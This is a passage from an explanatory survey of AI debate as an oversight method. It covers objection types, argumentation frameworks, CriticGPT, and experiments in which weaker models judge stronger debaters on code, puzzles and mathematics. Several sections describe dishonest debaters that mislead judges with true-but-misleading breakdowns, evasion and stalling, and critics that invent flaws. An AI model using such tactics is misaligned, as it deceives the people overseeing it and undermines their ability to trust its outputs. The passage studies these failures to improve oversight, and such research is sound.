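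An objection to an omission points to a missing step or a missing case. The proposer never stated that the function examines every element, or that it returns `best` at the end. These gaps are harmless if the code does both. The proposer also never considered lists of negative numbers, and that gap is fatal. In each case the objection proves that the argument is incomplete, but somebody has to fill in the missing part to find out whether the gap matters.

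A critic can also object to the way the proposer broke the problem down. Suppose the proposer splits its claim into whether 0 is below every positive number and whether best ever decreases. The critic can accept both answers and object that they do not settle whether the function works. A better question is whether, after each element, best equals the largest number seen so far. On [−3, −1] it does not, because after the first element best is 0 and the largest number so far is −3. In the physics debates of Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater relied on misleading breakdowns like this, made up of true claims.

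Logically, most of these are inference objections, which fits Pollock's view that rebutting and undercutting cover every kind of objection. Separating them is still useful because they call for different replies. The proposer must define an ambiguous term or supply an omitted step, but a bad breakdown may force it to start its argument again.

### Material, trivial and false objections

An objection can be material, trivial or false, whatever its target. A material objection reports an error that makes the answer wrong, a trivial one reports something true that makes no difference, and a false one reports an error that does not exist. Trivial and false objections are both spurious, but they require different work from the judge. The judge has to reread the claim to dismiss the complaint about empty lists, and work out what the function returns to dismiss the one about [5, 5].

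Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, measure these qualities separately. They collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, where nobody can look up the right answer. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Correctness measures how far the critique's claims are true, centrality measures how important the issue it attacks is to the text, and strength measures how successfully it attacks that issue. A trivial objection can be correct and still score low on centrality or strength.

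Many objections fall between trivial and material. One text in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters need not think strategically. One critique is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally may still do better by voting for only one. Four raters scored this critique between 0.96 and 1 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, since it refutes one advantage among several. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but multiplying each rater's strength rating by their centrality rating gives a narrower range, 0.21 to 0.34. Cooper and colleagues recommend using only this product, because raters divide the same judgment between the two scales in different ways.

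A false objection can also target a claim that is central to the argument. Another text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes, so it makes no moral claim. Three experts gave the critique 1 for centrality and no more than 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

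A better critique attacks the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is already a moral claim. All three experts rated this critique's strength as 1. The two objections sound similar, and a judge that relies only on the rule that such arguments usually contain a hidden "ought" could accept either. Opus 4's rating was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, though Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

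The ratings are an imperfect standard. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most have no second rating. Model-written critiques are also disproportionately weak, so a model could predict many ratings from writing style alone.

### How objections and replies combine

Once a debate has several rounds, the judge has to work out which arguments survive. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a simple mathematical account of this. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which attack which others, without representing their content.

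An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks the attacker. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to *S*. The grounded extension is the smallest set *S* for which *F*(*S*) = *S*, and it contains the arguments that a cautious reasoner should accept. With finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* repeatedly until the set stops changing.

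Suppose that the debate about the function goes as follows:

- A (proposer): The function returns the largest number in any non-empty list.
- B (critic): It returns 0 for [−3, −1].
- C (proposer): The program only handles people's ages, so that list never occurs.
- D (critic): The claim was about any non-empty list, not only lists of ages.

Each argument attacks the one before it. If the debate stops after C, nothing attacks C, so C is acceptable even with respect to the empty set. C then defends A against B:

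*F*(∅) = {C}, *F*({C}) = {A, C}, *F*({A, C}) = {A, C}.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the proposer's claim stands. If the critic adds D, then D is the argument without an attacker, and it defends B against C:

*F*(∅) = {D}, *F*({D}) = {B, D}, *F*({B, D}) = {B, D}.

The grounded extension is now {B, D}, so the claim fails. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In any chain of this kind, the last argument stands, along with every second argument counting back from it, so A survives if the chain has an odd number of arguments.

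The framework leaves out whether an attack is true. The claim about the function is false, but it stands if the critic runs out of turns after C. A true claim can fail just as easily. If the function set best to the first number in the list, it would be correct, but the false objection about [5, 5] would defeat the claim unless the proposer replied. In a debate, the judge has to decide which attacks are genuine before the calculation can begin.

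The definition of acceptability also requires an answer to every attack. If a critic raises twenty objections, the proposer must answer all twenty unless the judge first throws out the trivial ones. Irving and colleagues gave the critic the same advantage when they let it win by refuting a single argument. In practice, the proposer therefore needs limits on length.

Dung's account also helps explain why refutation is useful in a debate. In one of his examples, one argument concludes that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and another concludes that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other and no third argument attacks either, so the grounded extension is empty. Double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate case for each of two answers, can have the same structure. An objection to one of the inferences, such as that Nixon had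 given up the Quakers' pacifism, would break the tie.

Attacks between whole arguments do not show which part of an argument an objection targets, but ASPIC+ supplies the structure needed to show this. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a practical version, in which a language model turns a text into a diagram of its arguments. The objection "the sprinkler ran overnight" blocks the inference from a wet lawn to rain without denying that the lawn is wet. When the model identifies an undercutting objection like this one, the system adds an empty point between the premise and the conclusion for the objection to attack.

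Even with this structure, the outcome depends on how the judge weighs the arguments. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had models with different philosophical outlooks debate whether free will exists, while another model scored each objection and reply. An empiricist won when the scores reflected logic alone, or logic and duty-based ethics together. When they reflected ethics alone, a believer in the supernatural won with similar arguments. All the models were copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, and each scoring method was used in ten debates.

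Their system also calculates how a successful objection weakens the claims and positions that depend on its target. Each claim has a strength between 0 and 1 that cannot exceed that of its weakest premise. With the default settings, the strength of a position resting on *n* claims is their average strength multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), so three claims of strength 0.8 give a position of strength 0.6. If an objection reduces a premise shared by two of those claims to 0.3, the position's strength falls to 0.35. This rule may suit philosophical positions with many supports, but it does not suit proofs, because it limits a position resting on a single claim to 0.5 even if that claim is certain.

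### Where a critic can find objections

A critic does not have to think of every objection from scratch. The philosopher Douglas Walton and others catalogued argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument, and attached critical questions to them. In an appeal to expert opinion, someone is an expert in a field, that person asserts a claim within the field, and so the claim is plausibly true. Suppose the proposer adds that Lee, an expert programmer, has reviewed the function and says it works. The critical questions then lead to objections of all three kinds:

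| Critical question | Applied to Lee | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | How much programming has Lee done? | Premise |
| Is the claim within the expert's field? | Does Lee know this programming language? | Premise |
| What did the expert actually assert? | Did Lee mean any list, or only lists of ages? | Premise |
| Is the expert trustworthy? | Did Lee write the function? | Inference |
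| Do other experts agree? | Did another reviewer see it fail? | Conclusion |
| Does the expert have evidence? | Did Lee test a list of negative numbers? | Inference |

A critical question becomes an objection only when the critic gives a reason to doubt the argument. If the critic only asks whether Lee wrote the function, it has given the judge no reason to think Lee did. The question is still useful because it shows the proposer what the argument depends on, and a failure to answer may be informative. But if the judge counts unanswered questions against the proposer, the critic can create doubt very easily.

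Safety engineers use a related method to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the people making the case list the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and try to eliminate them one by one. They classify defeaters by target, much as ASPIC+ does.

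Suppose the evidence that the function works is that it passed a hundred tests. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: the function fails if every number is negative. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the tests may have run on an older version. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the tests to the claim: the tests may have included no lists of negative numbers. If the engineers eliminate two of the three, they record their confidence as 2|3, which means that one known reason for doubt remains, not that the probability is two thirds.

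Even 3|3 would not mean certainty, because the engineers can only count doubts that somebody has thought of. An outside critic could help most by adding defeaters that are missing from the case. The number eliminated also doesn't show how much each one mattered, so eliminating ten trivial defeaters could make a weak case look thorough.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose combining several of these ideas in the records AI agents keep of their reasoning. An agent would have to record its claim, the evidence, possible defeaters and a verdict before saving a memory or carrying out a plan. The paper proposes a benchmark but includes no experimental results.

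### Tests with language models

The most direct evidence on whether models can raise these kinds of objection comes from research on critical questions. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions, and used Walton's templates and Llama 3 70B to produce 4,976 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers judged whether the answer to each question could challenge an argument in the passage. They labelled 60.9% of the questions useful, 23.2% valid but unlikely to challenge anything, and 15.9% invalid, for example because the reasoning was wrong or the question would fit any text. These percentages are for the templates and the model combined, so they don't measure Llama's performance alone.

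Recognising a useful question proved hard. Two human annotators reached an agreement of 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked language models to apply the same labels directly, none scored above 0.1 against the human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57 when it only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled. It could tell that two questions asked for the same information, but not whether the information would matter. A judge needs that second ability to separate a material objection from a trivial one. The models tested as labellers date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

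A shared task in 2025 used the same data and asked each system for three questions per passage. In the winning entry, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), one prompt gave a model the argumentation schemes in the passage and had it write a set of questions. Another told a model to act as a strict and sceptical judge and select the best three. A debate critic with a tight word limit might also benefit from drafting several objections and then selecting among them, since its first may not be its strongest.

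Other tests focus on a single target. *RPCBench* (2026) sorts faulty premises in requests to recommendation systems into ten types and tests whether models notice and locate them without being asked. This task is closer to raising a premise objection than to the full work of a critic, because the faulty premise is in a user's request and no opponent defends it.

No published debate experiment seems to directly compare premise, inference and conclusion objections. Giovannelli and Kent build ASPIC+'s types of attack into their system, but their main experiments vary the judge's values, the participants and the topic. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) varies how much reasoning accompanies a challenge to a model's answer, from a full argument to a bare alternative answer, but not what the challenge targets. A direct comparison would need to show the judge the same flaw in different forms, such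 as "this step assumes a number of at least 0" and "try [−3, −1]". It would also need correct answers with faulty arguments, because those are the cases where a judge who mistakes an inference objection for a conclusion objection will reach the wrong verdict.

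## Objections a weaker judge can check

An objection is testimony if the judge's only reason to believe it is that the critic made it. "This program fails on some inputs" is testimony even when it is true. If the critic names an input, the judge can work through that case without finding the fault or solving the problem on its own. This matters most to a weak judge, which has few other ways to tell whether a critic has found an error or only sounds as if it has.

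### Four forms of evidence

A counterexample input is a single input on which the answer fails. In one debate from the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number *s*, where a node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected values of *s* below *n* as too small. The critic objected that the total is always at least 2*n* − 1, and the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. Only two trees have three nodes, a root with two children and a chain, and their totals are 5 and 6. The correct output is therefore "No", but the program would print a tree. Without the critic, the same judge had worked through the sample inputs in the problem statement and accepted the program.

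To verify a counterexample, the judge must check that the problem allows the input, work out the correct output, and run or trace the program. It then doesn't have to trust the critic, but it still relies on the problem statement to determine the correct output. Elasky and colleagues left BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, out of their main experiment, and they flagged faults in 646 of the tasks when they reviewed it. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, but for 1 to 10 January its test required nine entries instead of ten. A critic could truthfully report that a sensible program fails that test.

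A judge that cannot run the program also has to trust somebody's trace of it. In another debate, the critic traced a correct program and concluded that it printed −1 instead of the right output, 3. The critic had skipped a line that reduces a counter at the end of each loop. The trace looked normal, so a judge would have had to redo it to notice the omission.

An exact quotation is the easiest evidence to check, since the judge or a piece of software only has to compare two strings of text. One critic objected that a row of the proposer's grid had a 7 in a certain position, when it had a 6. The judge could catch this error by looking at one cell. But an accurate quotation can still mislead, because a later passage may withdraw the statement, or the speaker in the source may be lying. A judge that has the source can read the surrounding text. Otherwise, it has to trust the debaters to quote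 whatever matters.

A critic can object to a calculation by recomputing one line and correcting it. Saunders and colleagues trained models on sums such as 505,579 + 900,050, with 1,505,629 as a proposed answer. The critic had to name a wrong digit and supply the right one, in this case a 4 in the hundred-thousands place. The judge can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 and checking that the column to the right, 0 + 0, carries nothing over. In a longer derivation, the judge must also follow the corrected value through to the end. Otherwise it is trusting the critic's claim that the error changes the answer.

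Checking a contradiction between two quoted statements requires even less knowledge of the subject. A judge who confirms that both quotations are real and describe the same thing in the same sense can conclude that at least one is false. One judge in the Elasky experiment traced the same program on the same input twice in a single verdict, and got 1121212 once and 1111122 the other time. Anyone could tell, without reading the program, that something had gone wrong. But a judge can't tell from a contradiction alone which statement is false (here both were), or whether the answer depends on either of them.

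### Early studies of written criticism

Research on AI critics began with the question of whether written criticism helps people find flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write as many criticisms as they could of summaries of long passages. Some participants saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those participants produced about 50% more criticisms than people working alone, although most of the additional ones concerned minor faults.

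A longer list of criticisms might only mean that people had accepted bad suggestions. The researchers therefore had some authors hide a flaw in the summaries they wrote. Readers found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The authors considered 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

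The same study shows that an objection can be easy to check but hard to produce. In a 3-SAT problem, the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, and a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions does. To refute a proposed solution, a critic only has to name a broken clause, and the judge then checks three values. But the models were better at recognising a bad solution than at naming a clause it broke. On reading-comprehension questions, by contrast, the models' written criticism did better than their own score for whether an answer was flawed.

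McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of by imitation. Contractors working for OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict their ratings. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the code, so a reader could see which lines it objected to.

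For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Evaluators preferred model-written criticism to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that a model had made unprompted.

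The critics also invented bugs and raised nitpicks, which are trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues rated these separately from the bugs caught, because a single criticism can report a serious bug and also make a false claim. Longer criticisms caught more bugs but contained more inventions and nitpicks. To control the trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate criticisms for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

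reward-model score + *k* × number of quoted passages,

where a larger *k* favours longer criticisms. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mostly acted as a check on the critic.

However, the evaluators in this study could check each criticism against a description of the known bug, which a debate judge would not have. The study is better evidence that a critic can find bugs than that a weaker judge can recognise them. Its models, and those of Saunders and colleagues, are also several generations old. The 2026 Elasky experiment uses newer models, and its judges must reach a verdict without knowing where the bug is.

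### Hidden and visible information

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from a different setting, where the judge cannot see the text under discussion. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. Software marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched the story. The judge could therefore trust the quoted words, but not necessarily the debater's selection or interpretation of them. Both AI and human judges were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than when they answered with neither the story nor a debate.

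We should not expect a gain this large when the judge can see everything. A judge who can't see the story lacks facts, and almost any relevant quotation supplies some. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, and the critic quotes a line in which the captain reads the engineer's report. That line may decide the question for this judge. A judge who has the story already has the line, so the quotation helps only if the judge overlooked it or missed its significance. When the question is whether a program or a proof is correct, there may be no line that states the error, and the critic has to work it out.

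Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates with AI judges weaker than the debaters. When only the debaters could see the source text, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, as in the tests of mathematics and logic, the results were mixed. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had found.

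The baseline also matters. A judge who hasn't seen the story does little better than guessing, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a judge who sees a whole programming problem may solve it unaided. The results with hidden text still apply where a model has read more than its overseer, such as a large archive of documents. They are weak evidence about mathematics and code, for which the Elasky experiment is a closer test.

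### A test in which the judge sees everything

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge labelled each proposed answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked these labels against hidden tests for the programming problems and the exact target grids for the puzzles.

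The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, F1 is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of answers that rightly received the label, *FP* the number that wrongly received it, and *FN* the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The measure gives little credit to a judge that agrees with every proposer.

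The table gives the macro-F1 scores under the main prompt. The critic's scores follow from how often it agreed with right and wrong answers, and the gain is debate's score minus consultancy's, in percentage points.

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
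| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the logic results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus pair runs from 6 to 26 points. The judges in the two logic pairs could solve few of the puzzles themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them, but after a debate it labelled more than 90% of the proposed answers correctly.

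In these three pairs, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, measured as a share of all answers, right and wrong. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from about 61% to 33% with the large Qwen pair and from 70% to 47% with Opus 4.5.

Part of this improvement comes from using consultancy as the baseline, because a proposer's speeches can persuade a judge to accept wrong answers. When Opus 4.5 saw only the bare answer, it falsely accepted answers in 16.0% of all cases and falsely rejected them in 21.0%. The figures were 27.7% and 2.5% after consultancy, and 18.5% and 0.8% after debate. Compared with the bare answer, debate helped Opus 4.5 by preventing false rejections. In the other two successful pairs, debate reduced false acceptances compared with both baselines.

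Giving the judge more to read does not seem to explain the benefit alone. In a preliminary test on code, double consultancy was not significantly better than single consultancy with the large Qwen pair and was worse with the small pair.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's macro-F1 was 12 to 20 points higher than that of a judge that saw only the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic had no meaningful lead. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at solving problems, so this difference alone does not predict whether a critic will help.

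When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge in debates between copies of itself, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, as this condition would suggest. Its verdicts after debate were about as good as the smaller judge's, but it needed less help to reach them.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. In the main prompt, the researchers told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and do their own verification. When they removed these and related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did much better after consultancy, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate for that pair. The demanding prompt had apparently led the judge to reject correct programs for faults it had made up.

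Telling a judge to verify is not enough if its own checking is unreliable. For example, the judge that produced two different outputs for one input claimed that one line would overwrite the last entry in a list, although the line just above it prevented this. The proposer and critic had rightly agreed that the program was correct. The simpler prompt does not always help either, since it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores.

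### A judge that checks the claim

The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection. In one gpt-oss debate, the program gave the right output for every *n* of at least 1, but for *n* = 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified the failing input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for *n* = 0 because of a special rule, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99, although tracing a few lines of code would have confirmed that the program was wrong.

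In a successful debate about a grid puzzle, the critic raised a possible fault, that the proposer's output grid contained more than one copy of the input pattern, and then dropped the objection. The judge went back to the five worked examples, confirmed that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the answer. Following the critic's opinion would have led the judge away from this objection, but the judge could still check it against the examples.

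To measure checking more generally, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had verified anything itself. Among correct verdicts reached with a critic present, the judge had done so in 91–100% of cases in the three successful pairs and 16–53% in the other two. No human reviewed these classifications.

A judge can also check an answer carefully but use the wrong test. When judges accepted wrong answers to the grid puzzles, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and tested it only on the cases the proposer offered. In a consultancy about the same puzzle, the consultant described the output as four copies and reflections of the input. The judge confirmed this row by row and accepted the answer, but one of the puzzle's worked examples would have refuted the description. A critic can help by giving the judge a different test to run.

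Critics objected to correct answers less often in debates on grid puzzles (0.8–1.7% of debates) than in debates on programming (3.0–10.7%). Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to make plausible when it has to fit several visible examples, while a faulty trace of a program can convince a judge that does not run the code. However, different models did the two kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

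The evidence that successful judges really verify objections is weaker than these examples suggest. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment, that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. With the large Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall should drop less if the judge checks each objection independently. But critics make more mistakes on hard questions, where the judge would do worse anyway, and each judge came from the same family of models as its critic, so the two may share blind spots. The post includes no tests with a critic and judge from different families.

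The evidence is therefore stronger for the first condition than for the second. Both rest on only five pairs, so Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and general ability could explain part of the pattern. The two null results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of roughly 3 to 5 points.

### What mathematics adds

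The June version of the post adds tests of three pairs of models on more than 700 competition mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy with the large Qwen pair (0.690 against 0.535) and the gpt-oss pair (0.746 against 0.682), but not clearly with the small Qwen pair (0.575 against 0.541). This brings the total to five successes in eight combinations of models and tasks. The gpt-oss pair gained in mathematics but not in code, so whether a critic helps can vary with the task, even for the same pair of models.

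Debate's gains are smaller when measured against judges that saw only the answer, which scored 0.641, 0.750 and 0.625 respectively. Against this baseline, debate raised the large Qwen judge's score by 5 points, made almost no difference to gpt-oss, and lowered the small Qwen judge's score by 5 points. Much of debate's apparent benefit in mathematics came from undoing the harm that a one-sided defence had caused.

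Mathematics may also be a poor fit for this kind of test when the judge rules only on the final answer. In an earlier version of the post, Elasky and colleagues reported that models often reached a correct answer through nonsensical steps, so even a sound objection to a step was weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

One reader of the post worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if those verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues replied by scoring random judges that accepted answers as often as the real judges did. For the large Qwen pair on code, the random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the effect accounts for about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful combinations, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

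### Why further speeches added little

Nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its first statement. The researchers compared full debates with a version that left out the proposer's rebuttals and the critic's later speeches, so the judge saw only the answer and the first statement. In the three successful pairs from the original experiment, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions in 94–99% of cases, and macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. With the small Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but the judge's macro-F1 did not improve.

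If the judge already has a counterexample it can trace, another speech about it may add little. The debaters also used their later turns poorly. One critic repeated its trace unchanged after the proposer pointed out that a line was missing. In another debate, the proposer quoted its grid again to show that it contained no 7, and the critic insisted that it did.

The result applies to verdicts on single answers by models that had no training in debate, and rebuttals may matter more during training. It also comes from tasks on which a critic can often state a complete objection in one message. In a long argument, the judge may have no single claim small enough to check until the debaters narrow their disagreement.

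## Narrowing a dispute to a single step

Debaters do not reliably narrow a disagreement when the rules leave it up to them. Barnes and colleagues found this at OpenAI in 2019, while developing the physics debates that exposed the problem of misleading breakdowns. Their debaters first took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. The researchers then brought in capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

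One reason was that a dishonest debater could avoid a question with little penalty. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant, then asked a different question of its own. Barnes and colleagues read this as an attempt to stall and take control of the debate. Judges struggled to track which questions had been answered, and in many debates each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point.

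Evasion of this kind takes away the honest side's main advantage. A case for a wrong answer contains a flaw, and if the critic can keep the debate on it, the proposer has to avoid every claim that would fail under close inspection. But a few strong passages may be enough to win if the proposer can draw the judge's attention elsewhere. The researchers therefore looked for rules that would force debaters to narrow the dispute. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

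### The 2019 rules

The rules divide a debate into rounds. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They then go through four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time, made up of two to four claims. The whole argument, including the statement it supports, can be at most 250 characters long.
2. Both debaters object to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to particular claims or to the structure of the argument.
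3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or the debaters reach a round limit. The judge then decides whether the last round's claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it, and that decision determines who wins the whole debate.

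Debaters need to be able to object to structure because, as in the ice-cube example, true claims can still lead to a wrong answer.

A debater that challenges an objection risks losing the whole debate over it, since that objection may become the next topic, so it should challenge only the objections it expects to defeat. The judge can therefore treat a conceded objection as probably sound, though not necessarily important, since a debater may sensibly concede a trivial fault. In the last permitted round, nobody can challenge an objection, so the judge has to assess it on its merits.

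The rules do not specify which challenged objection to pursue when there are several. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose in their experiments, to be conservative. A dishonest debater will pick the dispute it has the best chance of winning, so the honest debater must be able to win all of them. If the honest debater wins then, it should also win when the choice is neutral. This is only possible in an experiment, where the organisers know who is dishonest. Real debates would need another rule, such as choosing at random.

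### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute over how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
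| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To support a total of nine, the dishonest debater has to count an extra prime somewhere. If it correctly counts four primes between 10 and 20, it has to claim that there are five up to 10. The honest debater objects to this claim, which becomes the topic of round 2.

The dishonest debater now has to account for five primes up to 10. Three of them, 2, 3 and 5, are genuine, which leaves two between 5 and 10. It might try to count 5 twice, since "between 5 and 10" could include 5. The honest debater prevents this through cross-examination (questioning an opponent outside the main debate), which makes the dishonest debater commit to "greater than 5 and at most 10".

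In round 3, the dispute is only about the numbers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The debaters contest no further objections, so the judge decides. The judge can see that 7 is the only prime among the five numbers, so the dishonest debater loses the whole debate without the judge counting the primes up to 20.

The dishonest debater could have put the extra prime between 10 and 20 instead, and the honest debater would have challenged that count. It could also have given the correct counts for both halves and claimed that four and four make nine, and the honest debater would have objected to the structure. The dishonest debater cannot reach a wrong total if both counts and the addition are correct.

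A correct total can also come from incorrect counts. Suppose a proposer correctly says there are eight primes up to 20, but counts five up to 10 and three between 10 and 20. A critic could narrow the debate to the claim of five primes up to 10 and win, even though the total is right.

### How halving extends the judge's reach

The same method works on disputes far too large for a judge to go through in full. Irving and colleagues pointed out that it can shorten even an argument that runs in a single long sequence, with no branches to skip. The proposer states the conclusion of the first half, and the critic chooses which half to examine.

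Suppose a proposer carries out a computation of 1,024 steps and reports a wrong final state. It must also report the state after step 512, which the critic compares with the true state. If the reported state is wrong, the first half contains an error. If it is right, the second half must contain an error, because that half starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. The critic chooses a half that contains an error, the proposer reports the state in the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again.

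The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 steps to 512, then 256. After ten halvings, it is a single step, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the judge only has to check that step. About a million steps would take twenty halvings, and about a billion would take thirty. The proposer has to commit to each state before the critic chooses a half. Otherwise, the proposer could pick whichever midpoint made the disputed half look correct.

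Irving and colleagues apply halving to a much larger version of the prime problem, counting the primes below 2ⁿ. If *n* is 100, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. The proposer gives the total and the count for one half of the range, and the critic picks the half with a false count. After a hundred halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge has to add and subtract the subtotals and test that number for primality. If the proposer's total and later counts are all true, the critic has no winning move.

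Halving is unnecessary if the proposer has already written out every step. A critic who knows which of the 1,024 steps is wrong can name it at once, and the debate takes one round instead of ten. The proposer has to write much more, but the judge does not have to read it all.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge needs to read. They consider a computation made up of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If there are *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate the critic means, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. The total is

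log₂ *s* + 3,

or 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 23 for a million.

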